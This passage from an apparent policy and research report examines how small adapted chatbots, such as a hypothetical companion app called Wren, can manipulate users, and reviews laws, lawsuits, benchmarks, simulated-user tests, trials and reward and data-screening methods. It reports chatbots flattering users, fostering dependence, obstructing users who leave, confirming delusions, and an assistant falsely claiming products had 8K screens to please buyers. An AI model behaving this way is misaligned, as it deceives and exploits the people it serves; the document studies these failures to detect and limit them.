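The main argument for thresholds is that regulators can oversee only a limited number of providers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would bind 5 to 15 providers. In their published statement, they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they worried that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. In 2025, France and Germany had already pushed to raise the threshold. Compute is also practical to use because developers can estimate it easily and it combines model size and training data in one number. For dangers like weapon design, a much more capable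 model is probably much more dangerous.

Training compute is a poor guide to how much a model influences people. Llama-3.1-405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's compute threshold, and the 8-billion-parameter version is far below it. Yet when the reward model chose their replies, the two differed by only 0.8 points in persuasive effect. Attachment depended on how warm a chatbot was, which a developer can adjust without making it more capable. How readily models exploited customers varied more by developer than by size. Size does have some effect. The mid-sized Llama drew out more personal details than the small one, and current frontier models are probably more persuasive than small ones. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and never proposed it as a measure of influence.

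That doesn't mean regulators should lower the threshold. A line at 5 × 10²³ operations would catch many base models and commit scarce testers to examining them before anyone had added the fine-tuning, prompts and reply selection that turn a model into Wren. Frontier evaluators should concentrate on frontier models, as defenders of thresholds argue, but critics are right that influence needs a different trigger. A better one would be what an app does and how many people use it. Voluntary checks by app stores and model hosts could supply some of that scrutiny, but several laws already use triggers of this kind.

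### Rules that apply at any size

The AI Act's bans on certain practices apply to any AI system, and two of them concern influence. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

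Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A guilt trip that keeps someone chatting for another minute would almost certainly fall short. A chatbot that encourages a dependent user to gamble is a stronger case. The distortion can be an effect of the system rather than its aim, and the Act's preamble adds that nobody has to intend the harm. This makes it easier to apply the bans to manipulation that a chatbot learned from users' approval, though a firm could still argue that such a technique isn't "purposefully" manipulative. The list of vulnerabilities might cover a customer who is short of money but not one who is only lonely or gullible.

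The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote, including chatbots, as high-risk, whatever model they use. This classification brings duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for these systems to December 2027.

The EU's disclosure duties took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, firms have had to ensure that their chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Providers must also mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. None of this requires an app to disclose the goals it has been given. Participants in the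 experiments on hidden sales goals and covert political argument knew that they were talking to an AI, but this did not reveal its instructions to them.

Enforcement may be the weakest part. The AI Office supervises model providers directly, but national authorities do much of the policing of applications. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

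Regulators have sometimes acted sooner under older laws. EU consumer law forbids any trader from using misleading or aggressive commercial practices, and data protection law requires firms to have a legal basis for collecting personal details and to say honestly why they want them. A firm whose chatbot feigns sympathy to extract information would struggle to meet that standard. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement.

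### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers in New York and California, and regulators in China, have written rules specifically for AI companions. These rules all define a companion by what it does. New York's law, for example, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Wren would qualify regardless of how many parameters its model had.

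| Rules | Main duties | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a person | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California | Publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol; disclose that the chatbot is an AI if users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual content from them | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 |
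| China | Don't aim to replace social contact or induce dependence; remind users after two hours; make leaving easy; step in when users show signs of dependence | Internet regulator and other authorities | Put out for comment in December 2025 |

The two American laws deal mainly with emergencies and with mistaking a chatbot for a person, but the experiments on dependence found a different problem. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew attached to an AI even though they knew it was one. An early version of California's bill would have required firms to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. Under the law they passed, a firm can train its chatbot to maximise conversation length as long as it issues the reminders and follows the protocol.

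China's draft fits the evidence much more closely. It forbids services from obstructing users who want to leave, as chatbots did with the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. It also requires a safety assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This threshold is based on reach, so a small firm with a small model could cross it. Proving a breach is difficult, because it is hard to show that a service was "aiming" to induce dependence if its chatbot drifted towards doing so in training.

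### Character.AI and liability after harm

Where no rule requires a test in advance, lawsuits are the main check. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Other families also sued. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several of the families, so no court decided whether the app had caused a death.

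The claims concerned the design of the app, including how human its characters seemed and how it treated children. The size of the model played no part in the dispute, so a firm that downloads a small model could face the same claims. They also appear to have had some effect on the company, which stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, a little over a year after Garcia sued.

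Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company announced in December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Adult users' data will go to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

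Bankruptcy limits what liability can achieve, because people with unpaid claims have to share whatever selling the company's assets raises with the other creditors. Character.AI had a wealthy co-defendant and a platform worth buying. The firm behind an app like Wren might have neither, and would then have less to lose by not testing its chatbot before release.

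## Tests that miss the change and tests that find it

A small firm testing its chatbot will probably start with the tests that developers report when they release a model. These cover knowledge, reasoning and the refusal of dangerous requests, but they can miss changes that matter a lot to users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained chatbots to sound friendlier. The chatbots then made more factual mistakes, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

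### Friendlier and less accurate

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be more empathetic, informal and validating, with instructions not to change the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the open-weight models required only LoRA adapters and two or three graphics cards, so a companion-app firm could easily do the same.

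Before and after the training, each model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Some versions of the questions added a remark about the user's feelings, a wrong answer the user believed, or both.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
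| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points can only describe the models and conditions that did worst. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements of 470 replies.

On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who noticed that drop would probably blame clumsy fine-tuning rather than suspect that the chatbot had begun agreeing with users who were sad.

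To test whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13, so the warm style probably caused the damage. The researchers did not run this test on Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model in the study. Some of the damage to that model could have come from fine-tuning itself, and its lower knowledge score makes that more likely.

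The Oxford models' steady refusal rates also don't guarantee that a firm's own warm chatbot would keep its safeguards. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules. They found that the choice of training conversations affected how much protection a model lost.

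Safety tests missed such changes and also missed the targeting of 2 percent of users. To catch either, a firm should test the finished application in conversations like those its users have, with its base model as the control group. The application should run with its real system prompt, memory and reply selection.

### Manipulation benchmarks

Several research teams have built benchmarks for manipulation, meaning fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 messages designed to provoke six "dark patterns", such as flattering the user, favouring the developer's products or posing as a friend to keep someone talking. Each of fourteen models answered every message once, and three language models judged the answers.

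The judges found a dark pattern in 48 percent of answers on average. The rate was 59 percent for Mistral-7B (2023) and 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Mistral-7B's rate was 93 percent for fostering a false sense of friendship, the category closest to a companion app's business. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the test messages invite such behaviour. The average also includes a category for harmful content, such as help with crime, which is a different problem from manipulating the user.

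Kran and colleagues could not test the hidden system prompts of commercial chatbots. A deployer can test its own prompt by sending all 660 messages through its app. But each test is a single message, so the tests can't detect a chatbot that flatters someone for ten minutes before asking for anything.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four exchanges. It used 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping and life decisions. GPT-4o played the user and rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Four of the 13 models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was about as capable in general as those four. None of the 13 was a small open-weight model.

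Yue and colleagues also measured how well the simulated user kept its own judgement. This resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. GPT-4o generated the user's reactions and then rated the exchange, so the correlation may partly reflect how GPT-4o portrays manipulation rather than how manipulation affects people.

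*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these projects. It combines 26 benchmarks into a list of 460 desirable behaviours and 349 harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) simulated teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six exchanges, and GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7 percent of the time but avoided the harmful one only 53.1 percent of the time, and 44.6 percent for psychological harms. Models encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults.

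These figures also make the chatbots look worse than they would in normal use, because the simulated users were told to push for a failure and change tactics if the chatbot resisted. ImpactBench is more useful to a small developer as an example of how to build a test. It schedules certain moves in advance, such as having a student who can't choose a course mention at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close. With the schedule, repeated runs of a conversation differed in which planned points they covered 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent without it. A firm can use such a schedule to put the same pressure on its app and on the base model.

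### When the judge is wrong

All three benchmarks rely on language models as judges, and judges make mistakes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 percent of them. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. Two judges guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the agreement beyond chance, known as Cohen's kappa, was

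(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

where 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but it isn't good enough for finding rare behaviour. Suppose that a judge is wrong about one conversation in six, whether or not the conversation is manipulative, and that 20 of 1,000 conversations really are manipulative. The judge will flag about 17 of those and also about 163 harmless ones, so only 9 percent of its flags will be correct.

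*MentalManip* (2024) had a similar result when it used GPT-4 to search film dialogue for manipulation. The researchers examined 1,378 exchanges that GPT-4 had flagged and judged 464 of them, about a third, to be manipulative.

Comparing an application with its base model reduces this problem, because the judge raises false alarms about both. If the true rate of manipulation rises from 2 percent in the base model to 12 percent in the application, the rate reported by the judge in the example will rise from 18 to about 25 percent. The reported increase is about a third smaller than the true one but still visible. The comparison fails if the judge makes different mistakes about the two versions, for instance if it mistakes manipulation in a warm tone for kindness. Someone at the firm should therefore read a sample of conversations from both versions, including some that the judge passed.

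Judge models can also favour models from their own family. In the *DarkBench* tests, Gemini rated its own family's answers as less biased towards Google's products than the other two judges did. A firm that fine-tunes a Llama model should use a judge from another family, or at least check whether a second judge agrees.

### Trained detectors and predicted belief change

A developer can also train a small model to recognise manipulation. For this purpose, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, had larger models write conversations in which a chatbot tried to steer a user towards some choice, and seven people labelled 553 of them. The labellers saw manipulation in 84 percent of the conversations whose instructions asked for it, 75 percent of those that asked only for a persuasive chatbot, and 10 percent of those that asked only for a helpful one. A firm that writes "be persuasive"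 in a system prompt may therefore get manipulation without asking for it.

Contro and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). They concluded that neither was reliable enough to monitor real products. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labellers' agreement was 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative and 0.17 on whether it used "negging" (undermining someone's confidence with backhanded remarks). A detector trained on such labels can't be trusted to name the tactic. The data also came from scripts, most of them deliberately manipulative, whereas nearly all conversations in a real app may be harmless. False alarms would then multiply, as they did with the film dialogue.

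Even a perfect detector can't establish whether the user was influenced. When Shen and colleagues compared detectors' scores with people's changes in belief, the strongest correlation was 0.14, for a simple rating of overall persuasiveness. The correlations for measures of deception, manipulation or particular tactics were all close to zero.

Among the models that predicted the changes directly, GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.46. Llama-3.1-70B, which a firm can run itself, reached 0.44. But the predictions are of little use for individual users. GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, only slightly better than predicting the average change for everyone, since people's changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

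Averaging over many conversations cancels random errors but not systematic ones. Llama-3.1-70B overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average, about as much as the effect a developer might be looking for. It also did worse when the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, so its errors would not cancel in a comparison between a manipulative version and a harmless one. These predictions are better suited to choosing which conversations a person should read first.

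### Simulated vulnerable users

Reading conversations helps only if the test includes the people whom the chatbot treats badly. Suppose it targets 2 percent of users. The chance that a random sample of n test users includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

and this reaches 95 percent at n = 149. If the chatbot misbehaves with only three-quarters of the users it targets, the tester needs 199 to have the same chance of seeing it happen. The tester would also have to recognise that one conversation, and a judge that errs one time in six would surround it with 25 or more false alarms.

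Testing with invented users who are likely to be targeted is more efficient. If a firm tests 100 lonely or gullible characters and none gets a harmful reply, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of similar users would get one. But the firm has to guess who is at risk. A chatbot can learn to target people by something as arbitrary as their favourite colour, so the characters should also vary in whatever details the app's memory records.

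*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can reveal a lot when its characters are well chosen. Its 30 characters are based on 40 reports of real people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Some believed that the AI was sentient, some that they had a spiritual mission, and others had become emotionally dependent on it. A language model played each character for 16 turns, and the character grew more distressed until it mentioned self-harm or harming someone else. In a matched conversation, the same character went through the same distress without the delusion.

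| Model | Replies that confirmed the delusion to some degree |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B (2025) and Qwen3-30B (2025) | 53–61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and GPT-5.5 (2026) | Under 5% |

In the matched conversations without delusions, the rate was below 6 percent for every model. A test with only distressed users would therefore have found hardly any difference between a small open model and a frontier one. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, since Qwen3-30B did about as badly as models a quarter as large. None of the six had extra training for companionship, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that such training would make them agree with false beliefs more often.

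The automated judge in this study agreed well with trained human annotators about safety, with agreement scores of 0.72 to 0.82 for whether a reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or pointed the user to help. Agreement was only 0.31 to 0.55 for empathy, such as whether a reply validated the user's feelings, and the annotators often disagreed with each other. So a firm can rely on an automated judge more for checking whether a reply endorsed a belief than for checking whether it was kind.

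Tests of one message, or even four, could also end before a problem appears. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports an audit of nine chatbots with many kinds of simulated user, in which risks to mental health typically built up over several turns.

### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated users can be poor substitutes for real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people worked through 165 tasks with an AI assistant, and 31 language models played the same role for comparison. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to each other and too positive in their feedback, and they rarely showed realistic frustration. The assistants succeeded more often with them than with people.

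Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated shoppers underrated the assistant on hard tasks and overrated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

These two studies concern customer service, so they don't show how poorly simulated users work in tests for manipulation. A cooperative simulated user might give in to pressure that would only irritate a person. It might also fail to trigger a chatbot's worst behaviour, because it never acts like someone who is sulking, lying or drunk. Its reactions are therefore weak evidence of how a person would react. The chatbot's words are better evidence, because an app that tells a simulated gambler to place another bet has a fault however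 the gambler responds. Simulated users can reveal harmful behaviour, but they can't establish that an app is safe or measure how strongly it influences people.

### Walking through the live app

A test of the chatbot alone leaves out much of what keeps people using an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps on Android phones. One researcher followed a script in three stages: signing up; using every free feature; and subscribing, trying the paid features and cancelling. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to record what notifications the app sent and how the character greeted a returning user. Two people independently annotated recordings of the second and third stages.

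They recorded 87 dark patterns across the five apps in one category alone, misleading statements and hidden or delayed information, and the annotators disagreed about only four. Some of the designs they describe would never show up in a transcript. Linky has slot-machine games and daily tasks, and unknown characters or people send the user messages. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever someone opens a chat. Replika's characters keep a diary, which makes them seem to go on living while the app is closed.

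Counts like these don't measure harm, and an app with more screens gives annotators more to find. The researchers also sent only a few messages to each character, so they could have missed manipulation in conversation. The farewell test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on six apps can detect some of this with only a short chat and a goodbye. An app store, a regulator or a journalist could repeat both audits without the company's cooperation. The company can also run the same script with each feature switched on and off, which outsiders can't do.

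### Signs of over-reliance in real conversations

After release, a firm can study its users' conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) listed 14 behaviours linked to emotional over-reliance, including depending on the chatbot to manage difficult emotions and deferring to it on important decisions. Five annotators looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play.

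At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but visible harm to the person or their relationships appeared in only 10.5 percent, or about 12 conversations. An app that raised an alarm at every sign would flag most of its users. Repeated and combined behaviours accompanied harm more often, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns over time. But the study has too few cases of harm to show which patterns predict it. Many of the histories were also brief; half of those with usable dates covered less than a few hours, though a minority went on for months.

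Open-weight models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily, counting a behaviour as detected if at least one combination of model and set-up detected it. This is encouraging for a firm with little money, but the firm would have to choose one set-up in advance and would probably do less well. It would also need to check the results against human labels on its own conversations, because users of a flirtatious role-play app write differently from people who donate their chats to researchers.

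Transcripts show only some signs of dependence. They will show that a user tells the chatbot every night that they can't sleep without it, but a user who stops seeing friends may never mention it. To learn how much users want the chatbot and whether they benefit from it, the firm has to ask them how they feel or observe what happens when they stop using it.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Scanning such intimate conversations for signs of weakness is intrusive. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models on their own machines, so no outside AI company saw the donated chats, and they paraphrased the passages they published. A firm can do the same, but it will still end up with a list of the users who depend on it most, which a manipulative firm would want. Keeping only totals for each version of the app would reduce this risk, because the firm could see that a new version had made over-reliance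 more common without knowing which users were affected. Testing with simulated users before release avoids the problem entirely.

A detector could also work for the user instead of the firm. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built one that follows a conversation and warns the user about dark patterns. They chose an open-weight model so that the detector could eventually run on the user's own device.

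Researchers tested a warning tool on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. Without warnings, participants followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7 percent. Three other versions of the tool had no clear effect. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

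The same experiment shows why a firm can't rely on complaints alone. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any. When the messages were flattering, participants flagged 4 percent of them and followed the advice 77 percent of the time.

### Randomised trials with people

Only an experiment with people can show whether an app changes what they believe or do. Its cost depends mainly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

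n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 3 points,

n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 9 ≈ 1,090

or nearly 2,200 people in all. Asking for opinions before as well as after the conversation can reduce this. Changes in Shen and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 22, which brings the figure down to roughly 840 per group. A difference of 9 points, similar to the whole effect of a persuasive chatbot in the 19-model study, needs only 121.

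Harm to a few people takes a far larger trial to find, because averaging across all users dilutes it. If only 2 percent of users moved, by 25 points each, a trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the effect. Looking for targeting with simulated vulnerable users costs much less, though it can't confirm the effect on real people.

Akbulut and colleagues offer a good template for a trial. One group talked to a version of the chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read information cards. Afterwards participants could also commit to an action and put money behind their view, so the team could see whether a change of opinion affected what people did. The results differed between health, finance and public policy, and between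 Britain, the United States and India. A firm that sells budgeting advice in India therefore can't rely on a trial about British politics.

The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in total, but each group had only around 370 people if the groups were about the same size. By the formula above, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points but could easily miss one of 2 or 3 points.

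### What a small developer can afford

For a firm like the one behind Wren, computing time is a minor expense. Running 200 simulated users through 16 exchanges with both the app and its base model takes 6,400 chatbot replies, which a single graphics card can generate in a few hours. Paying people to read the conversations costs more. At five minutes each, 100 conversations take one person a little over eight hours, so having two people read the same 100 and compare their verdicts takes two or three days of work in total. A scripted walk-through of the app requires a phone and perhaps a few more days.

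A trial is the first item that might be too expensive. If each participant costs $4, including the recruitment company's fee, a trial large enough to detect a 9-point effect costs about $1,000, and one large enough to detect a 3-point effect costs about $8,700. A firm that sells political messaging or financial advice should be able to pay for the larger trial, and has reason to, because influence is a central risk of its product. A three-person company that makes a companion app might reasonably run only the smaller one.

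Neither trial would detect dependence, which takes weeks to develop. Firms that already compare app versions on live users could test for it more cheaply by asking everyone in each group, after a month, how much they enjoyed the app and whether they wished they used it less. If each group had 10,000 users, as Chai's did, and one in nine answered, each would supply about 1,100 responses. The firm would have to obtain users' consent and treat the answers with caution, since people who had already quit would be missing and the most attached users might be the most likely to reply.

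## What developers and hosts can do in training and operation

The fourth premise is that practices at the application layer could detect and limit the influence of small adapted models. Existing tests can detect some of this influence. How far a firm can limit it depends on decisions that start before training, when the firm chooses what to reward its chatbot for.

### Choosing the reward

Continued conversation and user approval are convenient training rewards because every chat provides them immediately, but any harm comes later and isn't included in the reward. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fair answer the first time, and the user will like it. Repeated over several weeks, the same answer can keep the user from facing the situation, but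 no single rating reflects that harm.

Heavy use, including long conversations, is also not good evidence that users are doing well. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used companion chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with very slightly lower wellbeing (estimated effects of −0.02 to −0.03). This is weak evidence of harm, partly because people were not assigned to a level of use, so unhappiness may have led to the heavy use.

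One alternative is to ask for the rating after the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with shopping assistants built on Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). The assistant could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before buying one or none. In ordinary training the customer rated the assistant straight after the chat. In the hindsight version, a simulation first revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers scored the real value of each decision, U, as follows:

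- U = 0 if the customer bought nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacked the feature they needed
- U = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid, otherwise

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 therefore scores 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but U fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Hindsight removes the incentive for such claims because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the assistant said about it.

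The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision, U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A firm that compared only end-of-chat ratings would have found the two assistants equally good. This is strong evidence for a better reward, and it comes from a small model and real people. But the purchases were imaginary, and shopping is an easy case because you can check who was right against a list of features. No such list exists for a companion app like Wren, and simulating how someone will feel after six months with it would be little more than guessing.

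### Rewarding wellbeing, accuracy or restraint

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one optional mode that is trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They have not tested this proposal, but they suggest three signals that could be used for training. The easiest is to score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as sympathising without endorsing the user's version of events. A harder option is to use a model that predicts from a partial conversation how things will turn out for the user. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by users' later regret or clarity, which requires following up with them.

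A prediction can spread a delayed reward over a conversation without changing what the chatbot is ultimately rewarded for. If r(t) is the real reward at turn t and Φ(t) the predicted outcome at that point, the chatbot receives

r(t) + Φ(t + 1) − Φ(t)

Adding up the turns cancels every prediction except the first and the last. If Φ is set to zero at the end, only −Φ at the start remains, and nothing the chatbot says can change it. The method speeds up learning, but someone still has to measure the real outcome, r.

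This is difficult for a small firm because a monthly survey of users provides far too little data to train a reward for individual replies. The firm could still use the survey to decide against releasing a version that lengthens conversations if more people wish they used the app less.

Critics of wellbeing rewards object that following up with users invades their privacy and that firms should not decide what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that the mode should be optional and collect as little data as possible, and that users should choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks along with them and one that challenges them. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. User consent is less able to address harm to other people. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic models made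 people less inclined to act considerately towards others. A survey of users would not reach the friends and partners affected.

Accuracy is easier to measure than wellbeing, and a firm can add it to the reward. But if the scores are simply summed, a charming reply can make up for a false one. When Meta trained on predicted hearts, it gave safety its own weight throughout, and safety scores still fell. Where an app selects among candidate replies, it works better to discard any that fail an accuracy check and then send the most engaging of the rest. Selection will still favour errors that the checker misses, but four candidates give few chances for such errors to appear. Training against a filter gives many more, as happened with the booking assistant that learned to discourage its users.

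A firm can also cap the reward for engagement. If m is the number of messages a user sends in a conversation, a reward of min(m, 10) treats a conversation of sixty messages the same as one of ten. This removes the incentive to keep a user talking past the tenth message. The cap doesn't affect how the chatbot gets the first ten, so a guilt trip in a short conversation would be rewarded as much as before.

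### Screening the training data

Even with a sensible reward, the training examples may teach a trait that nobody wanted. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic in 2025, proposed looking for such traits inside the model. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (both 2024), so it suits small models. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one:

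1. Describe the trait in words, for example "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of prompt, and record its activations at one layer, averaged over each reply.
3. Subtract the average for the suppressed replies from the average for the encouraged ones. The difference is the vector v.
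4. Repeat this for other layers and keep the one where adding v changes the model's behaviour most.

The vector can then score a training example before any training takes place. Let a(x, y) be the activations when the model reads message x with the training reply y, and a(x, y′) the activations with the reply y′ that it would have written itself. The score is

d = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training reply measures 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply measures 2, the difference d is 3, and the example will probably push the model towards flattery. The subtraction matters because training on an example changes the model little if the model would already have flattered the user just as much.

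Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this independently on the same two models. They mixed equal numbers of harmless and bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice or faulty code, ranked them all by score, and retrained the models without the highest-scoring ones. The models then showed less malice or sycophancy. The method worked best when the bad examples resembled the trait. When the data consisted of wrong answers to maths problems and the trait was malice, the score was less reliable, and a faster version that leaves out y′ sometimes failed completely.

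Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 with the faster version, compared with 19 minutes for a method that estimates each example's effect on the model's weights. At 142 seconds per 1,000, scoring 9,000 examples of similar length would take about 21 minutes, so the time required is not a good reason to skip the check. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B (2024) on real conversations written by volunteers, using only the 5 percent that the faster version rated safest. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the conversations, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything. Some of that benefit may come from training on less data, and 2.3 was already low.

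Screening finds only what the firm thinks to look for. The detector in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured eight traits chosen in advance and could not flag data that would cause other problems. A firm that screened for flattery could easily miss examples that teach a chatbot to sulk when people leave. Someone could also use the scores to select harmful data. Kowal and colleagues found that training on only the worst 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full mixture.

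### Steering the model while it trains

A firm that needs the data despite the trait that comes with it can use preventative steering, which adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to reproduce the examples, so if the vector already supplies a trait such as flattery, training changes the weights less to produce it. Subtracting the vector while the chatbot is running also suppresses the trait but disrupts the model more.

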